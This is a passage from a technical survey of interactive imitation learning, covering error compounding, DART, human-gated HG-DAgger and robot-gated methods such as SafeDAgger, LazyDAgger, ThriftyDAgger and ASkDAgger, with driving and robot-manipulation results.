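Neither the $T^2\epsilon$ bound nor the bound without $T$ is much use for a steering angle, because both count even the smallest difference from the expert as a mistake. More data doesn't fix this, as Simchowitz and colleagues show with a smooth function on the interval from 0 to 1. A learner can get within about $1/n$ of the function from $n$ exact samples, but the probability that it gives exactly the right value at a new point is zero. Some error therefore remains at nearly every step, and the outcome depends on how those errors affect later states.

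In the worst case for stable systems, the error grows by a factor of at least 1.05 per step, or about 130 over 100 steps, until it reaches a ceiling. The result applies to every method that learns only from demonstrations, even one that knows the cost function. It assumes that the learner doesn't know how the system responds to its actions, and that its policy is smooth, depends only on the current state, and has no randomness beyond noise that is the same in every state.

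A one-dimensional example shows why those restrictions on the policy matter. Let the car's distance from the centre of the lane follow

$$x_{t+1} = \pm 1.2\,x_t + u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the steering and the learner doesn't know which sign applies. If it steers in fixed proportion to $x_t$, the error grows by at least 1.2 per step under one of the two signs. But if it alternates between $u_t = -1.2x_t$ and $u_t = 1.2x_t$, one of the first two steps must bring the car exactly to the centre, where it stays. Before that, the error is never more than 2.4 times its initial size.

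Two techniques popular in robotics break the same restrictions. *Action chunking* commits the robot to several actions before it looks again, and a *diffusion policy* generates actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, so its randomness can vary with the state. In simulations of the worst-case system, ordinary cloning did worse on its own runs as training went on, even as its error on held-out demonstrations fell. Diffusion policies did better, and chunking eliminated the exponential growth in error. But if the system is unstable without control and has enough dimensions, the error can still at least double at every step, whatever kind of policy the learner uses.

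These are worst cases, and the walking robot in Foster and colleagues' experiments also had continuous actions. The robot's tolerance of small errors probably explains its flat curve better than a theorem about exact matches does.

Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that ordinary cloning with a smooth policy avoids exponential error growth if the expert's control is stabilising and the expert's states are spread smoothly over a region instead of lying along a narrow path. This holds even when the system is unstable without control. Random disturbances during the demonstrations can produce this spread, which is missing when a driver is perfectly steady.

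### Recording recoveries

DART, which Laskey and colleagues published in 2017, adds random noise to the expert's commands during demonstrations. When the noise pushes the car off course, the expert steers it back, so the recording includes recoveries. The expert supplies the correct steering, which Pomerleau had to calculate for his displaced road images. Because the learner doesn't have to drive during data collection, DART avoids the crashes of early DAgger rounds.

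The noise should resemble the learner's own mistakes. Wang and Kantor (2026), in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, summarise how DART estimates it. The program first measures how the learner's actions differ from the expert's on the noisy demonstrations,

$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\big(\hat\pi(s_t)-\pi^*(s_t)\big)\big(\hat\pi(s_t)-\pi^*(s_t)\big)^{\top}\right],$$

and then rescales the result:

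$$\Sigma^{\alpha} = \frac{\alpha}{T\,\mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma)}\,\hat\Sigma.$$

The matrix $\hat\Sigma$ determines how the noise is distributed across the controls. If the learner steers less accurately than it brakes, the steering gets more noise. The number $\alpha$, an estimate of the trained learner's total squared error over a run, sets the overall amount of noise. With steering as the only control, $T = 50$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the noise has a variance of 0.01, or a standard deviation of 0.1. But $\alpha$ needs tuning, and each new value requires another round of demonstrations from an expert who has to correct for the noise while driving.

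Wang and Kantor instead add the noise after the expert has finished. Their method still uses some interaction, because it starts from both demonstrations and recordings made with HG-DAgger, a form of DAgger in which the expert takes over when the learner is about to fail. The learner is a diffusion policy whose predictions determine the noise. The method sets the shape of the noise by comparing those predictions with the expert's actions along the recordings.

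The size is harder to measure, because a policy acting alone may go around an obstacle on the other side, and its distance from the recording then means little. The program therefore blends the expert's actions with the policy's by adding noise to the expert's action and using the diffusion policy to remove it. More noise gives the policy more influence over the result. The program simulates these blends at 13 settings, measures how far from the recording each one settles, and extrapolates to a policy acting alone.

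It then picks states at about that distance from the recorded takeovers and labels each with a smooth path back to the expert's trajectory. This is close to Pomerleau's approach, except that the displacement is measured rather than guessed. The method works because the actions are joint positions, so a short path between two nearby poses is easy to compute.

Wang and Kantor tested the method on two simulated tasks. In one, a planar arm with three links reached past obstacles. In the other, a six-jointed arm reached for a lever in a cramped engine room. The expert in both was a planning algorithm. They started each policy from 500 demonstrations and tested it three times on each of 100 scenes.

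| Success rate | Flat arm, round 1 | Flat arm, round 5 | Engine lever, round 1 | Engine lever, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning only (no rounds) | 68.0% | 68.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| HG-DAgger | 79.9% | 87.3% | 57.4% | 58.1% |
| Policy-Calibrated DAgger | 82.0% | 89.3% | 68.8% | 63.4% |

On the flat arm, calibrated noise added an average of 2.8 percentage points over five rounds, and the difference is fairly reliable because the whole process was repeated five times. Calibrated noise also did about as well as the best of five fixed noise levels chosen after the fact. The best fixed level got smaller as the policy improved. The largest level helped in the first round, but by the fifth it reached only 84.8%, compared with 87.3% for plain HG-DAgger.

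The results for the engine lever are much less certain. They come from three repetitions with standard errors of 4 to 6 points, and the advantage halved in the second round. The program also altered the arm's recorded joint positions without changing the camera image to match. Since a planner served as the expert throughout, the experiments don't test how much effort the method would save a person.

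### Where each side is right

The table compares recorded demonstrations with expert labels on the learner's own states. "One policy" means the learner uses the same policy at every step.

| Conditions | Demonstrations alone | Labels on the learner's states |
|---|---|---|
| One policy, class contains a deterministic expert, effort counted in runs | Enough; the bound is of order $R\ln\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$ (Foster and colleagues) | No improvement in general |
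| A separate policy for each step, cost of up to 1 per step | Loss can grow like $T^2$ | Loss grows like $uT$, so they help when mistakes are easy to repair |
| One policy, effort counted in labels, runs are free | Better if interactive labels are expensive | Better bound if a label costs less than $R/u$ times a recorded one (Li and Zhang) |
| Fatal early mistakes, plus states the expert never reaches | Leave the learner stuck in unfamiliar states | Slow to collect from scratch; work best after some demonstrations |
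| The learner can represent the expert's cost-to-go but not its policy | Number needed can grow with the number of states | Enough with a value-based method such as OVI (Viano and colleagues) |
| Continuous actions, narrow demonstrations, a smooth and simple policy | Error can grow exponentially with $T$ (Simchowitz and colleagues) | Useful for showing recoveries, if the expert can stabilise the system |
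| Continuous actions, a stabilising expert, well-spread demonstrations | Enough to avoid exponential growth with a smooth policy | Not needed for that purpose |

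## Human-gated intervention: HG-DAgger

The theory so far assumes that an expert's labels are equally good no matter who is driving. This holds for a planner, whose answer doesn't depend on whether anyone carries it out, but it is doubtful for people, who steer partly by feeling how the car responds. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), short for "human-gated DAgger", therefore lets a human supervisor decide when to take the wheel, keep it for as long as necessary, and provide labels only during that time. Much of the recent robotics work called DAgger collects its data this way.

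### Steering a car that doesn't respond

In plain DAgger with $\beta = 0$, the learner controls the car, and the person's steering is recorded but has no effect. Drivers normally turn the wheel a little, watch the effect and adjust. If the car drifts right and a correction of −0.2 does nothing, the driver will probably try −0.4 and then −0.6, partly because the car has drifted further and partly because the steering seems unresponsive. The program stores all three corrections as expert labels.

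With $\beta$ between 0 and 1, only some of the driver's commands take effect. The chance that control switches between the driver and the learner from one step to the next is $2\beta(1-\beta)$, which peaks at $\beta = 0.5$. At that peak, five decisions a second produce an average of 2.5 switches a second. Kelly and colleagues argue that the driver experiences this as a delay in the steering, and that people who sense they have lost some control tend to overcorrect. Pilots trying to steady an aircraft can make it swing more and more in the same way. Switching can even destabilise a car that either the driver or the learner could have kept stable alone.

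The person may also be sitting in the car while an unfinished policy drives it. A higher $\beta$ makes the ride safer and the labels better, but it also makes the data more like those used in behaviour cloning. Kelly and colleagues doubt that anyone can choose a good value in advance, and tuning it on a real car is expensive and risky.

Plain DAgger can still work with human experts. It worked for Ross and colleagues' drone, even though the pilot's commands also had no effect on its flight.

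### How HG-DAgger works

Kelly and colleagues write $x_t$ for the full state and $o_t$ for the learner's observation of it, because a human in the car notices many things that the learner's sensors don't report. The states that the human considers safe form the *permitted set* $\mathcal{P}$. The gating function is 1 outside this set and 0 inside it,

$$g(x_t) = \mathbb{1}[x_t \notin \mathcal{P}],$$

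and in round $i$ the car follows

$$\pi_i(x_t) = g(x_t)\,\pi_H(x_t) + \big(1-g(x_t)\big)\,\hat\pi_i(o_t),$$

where $\pi_H$ is the human and $\hat\pi_i$ the current learner. Nobody has to write $\mathcal{P}$ down. The program only registers when the human takes control and when the human gives it back. The full procedure is:

1. Train a first policy by behaviour cloning on human demonstrations.
2. Let the current policy drive while the human watches.
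3. When the car enters a state that the human considers unsafe, the human takes control, steers back to a safe region and then lets go.
4. Record the observation and the human's action at every step of the takeover, and nothing at the other steps.
5. After several runs, add the new pairs to all earlier data, train the next policy on the whole set, and return to step 2.

On the short road with the left-hand bend, suppose the human takes over at step 6, just after the cloned policy has missed the start of the bend. Two left turns bring the car back to the centre by step 8, and the human lets go. Adding those two labels to the ones from the first lap gives the same policy that DAgger reached with ten. But HG-DAgger has no label for the mistake itself, at step 5, because the human hadn't yet seen a reason to step in. DAgger does record that the expert would have steered left there. That label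 makes no difference to this learner, which can't detect bends, but it could help one with a camera.

The takeovers also provide an estimate of where the policy is unreliable. The learner is an *ensemble*, a group of neural networks that each propose an action. Let $C_t$ be the covariance matrix of their proposals for observation $o_t$. Its diagonal contains the variance of each command, and the learner's *doubt* is the length of that diagonal:

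$$d(o_t) = \lVert \mathrm{diag}(C_t) \rVert_2.$$

If the proposals have a variance of 0.03 for steering and 0.04 for speed, the doubt is 0.05. The networks should disagree most in situations rare in the training data.

Whenever the human takes over, the program logs the doubt at that moment. After the last round, it sets a threshold $\tau$ to the mean of the final quarter of the log. With $N$ takeovers and logged doubts $\mathcal{I}_1, \ldots, \mathcal{I}_N$,

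$$\tau = \frac{4}{N}\sum_{i > 3N/4}\mathcal{I}_i.$$

After 40 takeovers, for example, $\tau$ is the average of the last ten doubt values. The late takeovers are the most relevant because they interrupted policies close to the final one. States with a doubt of at most $\tau$ form the estimated safe set $\hat{\mathcal{P}}$. The threshold is not used in training, where the human alone decides who drives. The earlier EnsembleDAgger used doubt to decide when the learner may act, but it offered no way to choose the threshold.

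### The driving study

The task was to weave between cars parked about every 30 metres, each in a random lane, on a two-lane, one-way road. The learner received seven numbers, including its speed, its heading and the distance to the next obstacle in each lane, and it controlled steering and speed. All three methods started from a policy cloned from 10,000 human labels and then added about 2,000 labels in each of five rounds, though HG-DAgger collected fewer in its last round because the policy rarely needed a takeover. For DAgger, $\beta$ started at 0.85 and was multiplied by 0.85 after each round, so the human chose 44% of the actions in the fifth round.

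In simulation, HG-DAgger's policies improved faster and more steadily than the others, as measured by how often they hit a car or left the road. DAgger's policies became erratic in the later rounds. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the drivers felt more lag as the learner took more control. This is consistent with the chance that control would switch at each step, which rose from 26% in the first round to 49% in the fifth. But the study did not measure label quality directly, and it included no DAgger run with $\beta = 0$, which would have removed the switching. The slow schedule for $\beta$ may also have held DAgger back, as slow schedules did in Super Mario Bros.

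The researchers then trained policies on a real car driving among simulated obstacles. A safety driver sat in the car, while a second person who could see the simulated road used an extra steering wheel and pedals. With HG-DAgger, this person took control by turning the wheel and returned it by pressing a button. The table gives the results on five test layouts. The last column gives the Bhattacharyya distance between the distributions of each policy's steering angles and a human's, which is zero when the two are identical.

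| Method | Collisions | Road departures | Distance from human steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1 | 6 | 0.117 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 | 0.106 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 | 0.083 |

Kelly and colleagues warn that they have too little data for firm statistical conclusions and treat the result mainly as a reason for further tests. The reported rates imply that the cloned policy and DAgger's policy each drove about a kilometre. A policy that averages one collision per kilometre would drive a kilometre without a collision 37% of the time, so the difference between DAgger and HG-DAgger could easily be luck. The cloned policy's six departures are less likely to be luck.

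The evidence for the doubt threshold is stronger. In simulation, the researchers started the trained policy from similar positions inside and outside $\hat{\mathcal{P}}$. It had 0.6 collisions per kilometre when started inside and 7.5 when started outside. Starting inside, it also left the road one-twentieth as often and stayed off it less than half as long each time. For the policy trained on the real car, they also mapped $\hat{\mathcal{P}}$ on 40 random layouts, and $\tau$ was close to the best threshold for distinguishing free road from obstacles and verges. A moderately higher threshold classified dangerous places as safe.

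### States without labels

DAgger's guarantee doesn't carry over to HG-DAgger, and Kelly and colleagues don't offer another. The guarantee requires low average disagreement between the learner and the expert in states where the learner drives, and HG-DAgger has no labels there. Training on all takeovers so far is still Follow-the-Leader, but under the usual conditions this only keeps average disagreement low on the states in the data, where the human was driving. For the drone, Ross and colleagues could argue that the guarantee still held despite the pilot's rescues, because the pilot had labelled every state up to the rescue.

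Long takeovers make the mismatch worse. After a few seconds of human driving, the car is where a human would have taken it, and if the supervisor never gives back control, the data are just demonstrations. Wang and Kantor accept this in exchange for better labels and note that human-gated methods tend to do well in experiments anyway.

One response is to treat the absence of a takeover as approval and also train on the learner's own actions between takeovers. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pixel-UMI* on a two-armed mobile robot that folded cardboard boxes and hung up jackets. Its first policy, trained on recordings of people wearing matching grippers, got 6.8% of the way through the tasks on average. Operators then corrected it over two rounds, each with 60 successful runs per task. Training on the complete runs raised average progress to 50.7% after the first round and 79.8%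 after the second, compared with 47.3% and 69.8% when training on the takeovers alone. With 20 test runs per task, the ten-point difference after the second round is suggestive but not conclusive. Keeping only successful runs probably also helped, because it removed many of the learner's worst actions.

The lack of an intervention is least reliable as a sign of approval just before a takeover, when the learner is already making the mistake. In *Compliant Residual DAgger*, Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) found that a robot learned best when training drew more heavily on the moments just after a correction began. The success rate was lower when training also gave extra weight to the moments just before the correction.

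Those moments are still useful for learning when help is needed. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) describes a robot with a detector that switches a learned correction on and off. A detector trained on states from within human corrections never switched the correction on in ten unassisted runs, while one trained on the states just before the corrections did so in all ten. This makes sense because a robot working alone reaches the states that precede a correction but has no human to move it into the states that follow. Even the better detector recognised only 17 of 36 held-out moments when a human had begun to correct the robot as it inserted a marker.

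A learner can also treat each takeover as a penalty to avoid. This lets it learn from the periods when the human doesn't intervene, without imitating its own actions in them. What it learns depends on the human's rule for taking over. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) identifies two kinds of rule that should bring such a learner closer to the expert's policy. The human can step in when the robot prefers an action that the expert wouldn't choose, or when it reaches a state that the expert wouldn't reach.

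### Results on recent robots

Many of the newer systems are *vision-language-action models*, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) describes human takeover as a way to turn the errors robots make while working into training data, and traces the practice to DAgger.

Takeovers can keep improving a policy after demonstrations have stopped helping. In *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot to fold clothes. Its success rate rose from 34% with 30 hours of demonstrations to 84% with 120 hours, but was 82% with 160. In a separate experiment, three rounds of takeovers raised the success rate of another version of the model from 58% to 74%, then 82%, then 93%. Each round mixed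 equal numbers of old demonstrations and new corrections, and collected more corrections for the parts of the task that failed most. The two experiments started from different models, so they don't show how an hour of corrections compares with an hour of demonstrations.

The largest test, in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), involved fleets of up to 96 robots. Several robots shared one policy while people watched and took over. On five tasks, including folding a T-shirt and packing a phone into its box, this raised the average success rate from 36.3% after cloning to 81.0%. The researchers tested each policy 120 times per task, on two robots that had contributed no training data. The final policy roughly matched the people who had taught it by operating the robots remotely, who succeeded about 81% of the time on the same tasks.

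Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, are more reserved about corrections. In *π*0.6*, they include takeovers in a system that also learns from its own successes and failures by reinforcement learning. They write that stepping in disrupts the robot's work, that even skilled operators do it inconsistently, and that corrections can fix large mistakes but not subtler faults such as slowness. The complete system more than doubled successful completions per hour on some of the hardest tasks, but this result doesn't show how much the takeovers contributed.

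Inconsistent corrections can still be useful. *BEE* (2026) builds on the observation that human corrections are reliable in some dimensions of movement and variable in others. Its learner predicts how a person would correct each planned movement and follows the prediction more closely where people tend to agree.

### Beginning and ending a takeover

Taking over is difficult when the robot arm is pressing on something. Unless the human immediately applies the same force as the robot, the arm jerks and the recording contains unintended movements. The system in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) displays the operator's pose next to the robot's so the two can be aligned, then blends from the robot's last hand command to the human's over two seconds. *Learning from Fleet Experience* instead drops the first moments of each takeover from the training data,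 because people hesitate or make sudden adjustments then. Very short takeovers may also be lost if the policy plans several actions at a time. Wang and Kantor discard any shorter than one plan.

Xu, Hou and colleagues avoid the handover. Their operator holds a handle on the arm and pushes gently while the policy keeps running, so the arm's motion combines the push with the policy's commands. A small additional network learns to add the human's adjustments, including the force to apply. The tasks were to flip up books lying on a shelf and to fit a belt around two pulleys, where the original policy succeeded 40% and 20% of the time. With 50 corrected runs per task, training the network on gentle pushes raised success to 100% and 70%, while training it on ordinary takeovers raised it to only 55% and 40%. Each figure comes from 20 trials, but the gap is large and appears on both tasks.

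In the same study, DAgger's retraining step had little effect. Averaged over three ways of collecting corrections, retraining the original policy on the old and new data together changed its success rate by −2 points on the books and +5 on the belt, apparently because the old data outweighed the corrections. Fine-tuning on the corrections alone lowered success by 30 and 15 points, respectively. Even good labels may have little effect if the training method doesn't suit a small amount of new data.

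Another question is how early the operator should step in. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, gave operators a headset that showed the arm's planned movement over the next 1.5 seconds. Their method, PHIL, also trains the policy to prefer the human's movement to the one the policy had planned at that moment. With a diffusion policy on four household tasks, PHIL succeeded in 70.3% of runs, compared with 44.0% for HG-DAgger with ordinary takeovers.

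That comparison changes both the timing of the takeovers and the training method. A second experiment, which used the fewest initial demonstrations, varied the two separately. The table shows its success rates, averaged over the four tasks, with five correction runs per task.

| Training method | Ordinary takeovers | Takeovers with a preview | Three ordinary, two with a preview |
|---|---|---|---|
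| HG-DAgger | 37% | 40% | 52% |
| PHIL | 31% | 54% | 12% |

The preview alone barely helped HG-DAgger. Mixing both kinds of takeover brought it almost level with PHIL's best result but made PHIL much worse. Each entry summarises 100 test runs, but all 100 depend on the same few correction runs, so the differences could partly reflect which mistakes happened to occur.

Jiang and colleagues found a clearer benefit in how the robots moved. Ordinary takeovers often begin after an error, so they contain recovery movements. Policies trained on these takeovers made unnecessary recovery movements about ten times as often as policies trained with the preview.

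Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RaC*, argue for including more recoveries in the data. They argue that a human who takes over a robot arm usually pushes the task forward from an unfamiliar state, so the learner must master a new skill from a few examples. They have operators move the robot back to a familiar state, complete the current step of the task, and end the run, so that no data come from later states that the human helped to reach. Backing out is easier to learn than finishing, because there are many acceptable places to return to, and it lets the robot try again. If each attempt to put a shirt on a hanger succeeds half the time and the robot can always back out of a failure, it succeeds within three attempts 87.5% of the time.

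On three real two-armed tasks, this approach achieved higher success rates than HG-DAgger-style corrections and improved faster as data accumulated. This is compatible with Jiang and colleagues' finding, since they counted only recoveries that the robot didn't need. The drivers in the original HG-DAgger study also steered back to a safe region before returning control, so in this respect *RaC* is closer to the 2018 method than much of the later practice is.

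### The supervisor's attention

HG-DAgger reduces the number of labels the expert has to give, but someone must still watch every run in full and react in time. Kelly and colleagues say the method is unsuitable where a person can't quickly recognise and respond to danger. If a driver takes a second to react, a car moving at 5 metres a second travels 5 metres in that time. At motorway speed it travels about 30 metres, which is the gap between two parked cars in their study.

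The fleet experiments suggest that human attention can limit how much HG-DAgger benefits from adding robots. When each robot worked for the same length of time, larger fleets improved results at first, but the gains levelled off on two of the harder tasks and reversed on a third. *Learning from Fleet Experience* gives limited human capacity to monitor and intervene as one possible reason. Training with a single robot could also leave the policy worse than the cloned one it started from on the three harder tasks, perhaps because it had adapted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits.

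Learning more from each correction would reduce the burden on operators. *OopsieRecover* (2026) points out that corrections stored only as state-action pairs generalise only if there are enough of them in similar states. Its operators also explain each correction briefly in words, and a vision-language model uses the explanation to infer the correction's purpose. With five to eight corrections per task, progress on real-world tasks rose from 35.1% to 61.0%.

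The fleet project eventually stopped collecting corrections. Starting from the policies trained with HG-DAgger, the robots learned from their own successful runs, with extra weight on the parts that resembled their recent failures. The average success rate rose from 81.0% to 97.3%. People still reset the scene and marked each run as a success or a failure, but they no longer had to demonstrate the right action. *UniIntervene++* (2026) keeps the corrections but gives most of the supervisor's work to a second learned system, which decides when to step in, what to do and when to return control. A human remains available in case that system fails.

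## Interventions requested by the learner

HG-DAgger requires a person to watch every run from start to finish. In *robot-gated* methods, a program determines when to call the expert, who can do other work until then. The program has to detect mistakes without access to the action the expert would have taken, so every method uses some measurement as a substitute for the expert's judgement.

### Predicted disagreement with the expert

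Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a second network to predict when the learner would disagree with the expert. Their method, SafeDAgger, calls a state unsafe if

$$\lVert \hat\pi(s) - \pi^*(s)\rVert^2 > \tau.$$

The expert's action is needed to train this classifier but not to use it. The procedure is:

1. The expert drives to produce one dataset for the policy and another for the classifier, and the program trains both.
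2. The learner drives, and the expert takes over wherever the classifier predicts an unsafe state.
3. The program adds only those states, with the expert's actions, to the policy's dataset.
4. It retrains the policy on all the data, retrains the classifier to match the new policy, and returns to step 2.

Zhang and Cho tested SafeDAgger in a car-racing simulator. The expert was a program with access to the positions of the other cars, while the learner received only a camera image. Zhang and Cho set $\tau = 0.0025$, which corresponds to a difference of 0.05 on a steering scale from −1 to 1. After cloning, the learner differed from the expert by more than this on 22% of the training examples.

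SafeDAgger and plain DAgger each added 70,000 labels over three rounds. DAgger labeled a random sample of all the states the learner visited, while SafeDAgger labeled states that its classifier marked unsafe. SafeDAgger's policy improved faster and drove the test tracks perfectly after the third round. With the classifier switched on, even the cloned policy drove perfectly, and the expert drove only 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic.

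The classifier initially learns only from states that the expert reached, so distribution shift can affect it too. Zhang and Cho expect the shift to affect it less than the policy, because telling a crowded road from an empty one is easier than steering. They also argue that raising $\tau$ gradually would preserve much of DAgger's guarantee, since the learner would end up driving alone. But SafeDAgger labels only unsafe states, so by then it would collect no labels.

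### Disagreement within an ensemble

The same steering error can be harmless on an open road and fatal beside a wall, so a fixed $\tau$ is too strict in one place and too lax in the other. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, therefore add a second condition based on an ensemble's doubt. The learner may act only if

$$\lVert \bar a(s) - \pi^*(s)\rVert^2 \le \tau \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma^2(s) \le \chi,$$

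where $\bar a$ is the ensemble's average action and $\sigma^2$ its variance. The argument is that experts keep their distance from danger, so dangerous states are rare in the data and should produce high variance.

Menda and colleagues compared the two conditions on balancing a pendulum, letting the learner act in the same number of states under each. With the doubt condition, the learner acted in states close to the labelled data, while with the disagreement condition it also acted in scattered and often dangerous states where its guess happened to match the expert's action. On a simulated running robot, doubt alone produced a better learner than disagreement alone for the same loss in the joint score of expert and learner. Using both conditions made the pair safer but improved the learner at only one of five settings, and only slightly.

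The full rule still requires the expert to supply an action at every step, as *CubeDAgger* (2025) notes. The learner can check only the doubt condition without an expert action.

### The cost of switching control

SafeDAgger decides afresh at every step, so control can pass back and forth many times in a run. Each switch costs a person time to stop other work, reach the controls and understand the situation. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, define the expert's burden as

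$$B = L\,C + D,$$

where $C$ is the expected number of switches in either direction, $D$ the expected number of expert actions, and $L$ the time one switch takes, measured in actions. Ten takeovers of two actions each cost $20L + 20$, while two takeovers of ten actions cost $4L + 20$. With $L = 5$, the burden is 120 in the first case and 40 in the second, for the same number of labels.

LazyDAgger starts a takeover as SafeDAgger does, when the classifier predicts a disagreement above a threshold $\beta_H$. While the expert is in control, the program can measure the disagreement directly by comparing the expert's action with the one the learner would have taken, and it returns control only when the disagreement falls below a lower threshold, $\beta_R$. Using two thresholds reduces switching, just as a heater that turns on at 18 degrees and off at 21 switches less often than one with a single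 set point. LazyDAgger also adds noise to the expert's actions, as DART does, so that each takeover covers more states.

On three simulated robots, LazyDAgger switched control 79%, 56% and 46% less often than SafeDAgger, but its takeovers were longer. On the second robot it reduced the total burden only if a switch took longer than 4.3 actions, and on the third only if a switch took longer than 7.6.

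Hoque and colleagues also had a person help a real robot smooth, align and fold a piece of cloth. The policy was trained on 20 demonstrations and didn't change during the test. In ten attempts per method, it never succeeded alone, but with help it succeeded twice under SafeDAgger's rule and eight times under LazyDAgger's. Over those ten attempts, SafeDAgger's rule switched control 53 times and used 34 human actions, while LazyDAgger's switched control 21 times and used 43. SafeDAgger's rule often returned control to the robot before the person had got the cloth past a difficult stage.

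### Novelty and risk under a budget

A state can be familiar and still difficult. Every demonstration of placing a ring over a peg includes the moment when the two must line up, so the ensemble may agree there, yet a small error can make the robot fail. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, therefore call the expert when a state is either novel or risky. Novelty is the variance among five networks, and risk is the estimated chance that the learner will fail from here,

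$$\mathrm{Risk}(s,a) = 1 - \hat Q(s,a),$$

where $\hat Q$ estimates the probability, slightly discounted for delay, that the learner will reach the goal after taking action $a$. Training $\hat Q$ requires a signal that shows when the robot has reached the goal, which DAgger doesn't need. The rule is:

- **Call the expert** if $\mathrm{Novelty}(s) > \delta_h$ or $\mathrm{Risk}(s,\hat\pi(s)) > \beta_h$.
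- **Return control** if $\lVert\hat\pi(s)-\pi^*(s)\rVert^2 < \delta_r$ and $\mathrm{Risk}(s,\hat\pi(s)) < \beta_r$.

The user sets only a budget $\alpha$, the desired share of steps at which the program calls the expert. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the program sets $\delta_h$ and $\beta_h$ so that 1% of the states the learner has visited are novel enough to trigger a call and 1% are risky enough. The thresholds for returning control are $\delta_r$, the learner's average disagreement with the expert on the expert's states, and $\beta_r$, the median risk of the states the learner has visited. After each run, the program recalculates the thresholds, retrains the policy on the expert's actions and updates $\hat Q$ on all the data.

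The main test was the ring task in simulation. Each interactive method started from 30 demonstrations and ran for 10,000 steps. The researchers then tested the final policy 100 times without help. Behaviour cloning received 15 more demonstrations instead of corrections.

| Method | Takeovers in training | Expert actions added | Success without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | none | 1,317 | 24% |
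| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 48% |
| HG-DAgger | 124 | 1,705 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger, risk only | 60 | 2,555 | 49% |
| ThriftyDAgger, novelty only | 87 | 936 | 49% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 4,153 | 73% |

ThriftyDAgger produced the best policy, but it also collected 2.4 times as many expert actions as HG-DAgger. The extra data may explain part of its lead, though not necessarily all of it, since the risk-only version also collected more than HG-DAgger and did worse. The budget limits how often the program calls the expert but not how long each takeover lasts, and takeovers averaged 49 actions with ThriftyDAgger and 14 with HG-DAgger. The two triggers have separate budgets, and together they fired at 1.9% of steps.

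ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger performed similarly on two other tasks. In simulated block stacking, ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded in 52% of tests and HG-DAgger's in 56%. When a surgical robot had to thread a cable around four pegs, ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger's in 10, after nearly equal numbers of expert actions.

In a user study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots doing the ring task for 350 steps. With the robot-gated methods, participants played a card-matching game until a chime signaled them to intervene. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots instead of playing the game.

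| Average per participant | HG-DAgger | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 10.6 | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Human actions | 198 | 234 | 220 | 179 |
| Rings placed | 5.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Card pairs found | no game | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 |

Participants found HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger more demanding and frustrating than the other two methods. They struggled to keep track of three robots at once with HG-DAgger, and complained that SafeDAgger kept calling them back for nearly identical states. The sample is small, but every participant used all four methods, and ThriftyDAgger's lead in rings placed is large compared with the variation between people.

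### Showing the expert a plan

When the methods above call the expert, they ignore what the learner was about to do. In *ASkDAgger* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025), the expert sees the learner's plan and judges it. This suits robots with ready-made skills such as grasping and placing, where the learner only has to choose a position. It would not suit steering, which needs several decisions a second.

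If the plan is right, the person approves it, and the program stores it as a demonstration. If it is wrong, the person marks the correct positions, which Luijkx and colleagues call an annotation. The person can also store a wrong plan under a different command that it fits. For example, if the robot is told to insert a red bolt but plans to pick up a yellow one, the person can store that plan under the command for the yellow bolt.

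These answers show how often the learner is wrong at each level of uncertainty, which lets the program adjust its threshold. The user can set a target for *sensitivity* (the share of wrong plans that lead to a call), *specificity* (the share of correct plans that go ahead without one) or the overall success rate. For sensitivity, the program works as follows:

1. Take the most recent plans and correct their uncertainty scores for the learner's progress since then.
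2. Fit a curve to the plans that the person judged, giving the probability that a plan is wrong at each level of uncertainty.
3. Mark each unjudged plan as right or wrong at random, using the probability from the curve.
4. Find the threshold that would have met the target. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several times and use the median threshold.

The program also calls at random with probability $p$, whatever the uncertainty. If it didn't, it would never get answers about plans made with low uncertainty. If the threshold alone catches a fraction $\sigma_\gamma$ of the wrong plans, the total sensitivity is

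$$\sigma = \sigma_\gamma + p\,(1-\sigma_\gamma).$$

For a target sensitivity of 0.9 with $p = 0.2$, the threshold itself has to catch 87.5% of wrong plans. In a test on recognising handwritten digits with the same target, the method achieved a sensitivity of 0.899, compared with 0.628 without step 3.

Luijkx and colleagues then trained a pick-and-place policy on four simulated tasks, with a program as the expert. ASkDAgger matched or beat SafeDAgger and ThriftyDAgger with substantially fewer annotations, because approvals and relabelled plans made up much of its data. It also did better on commands about objects not mentioned in the training commands. The learner had sometimes picked up those objects by mistake, and relabelling turned these mistakes into demonstrations.

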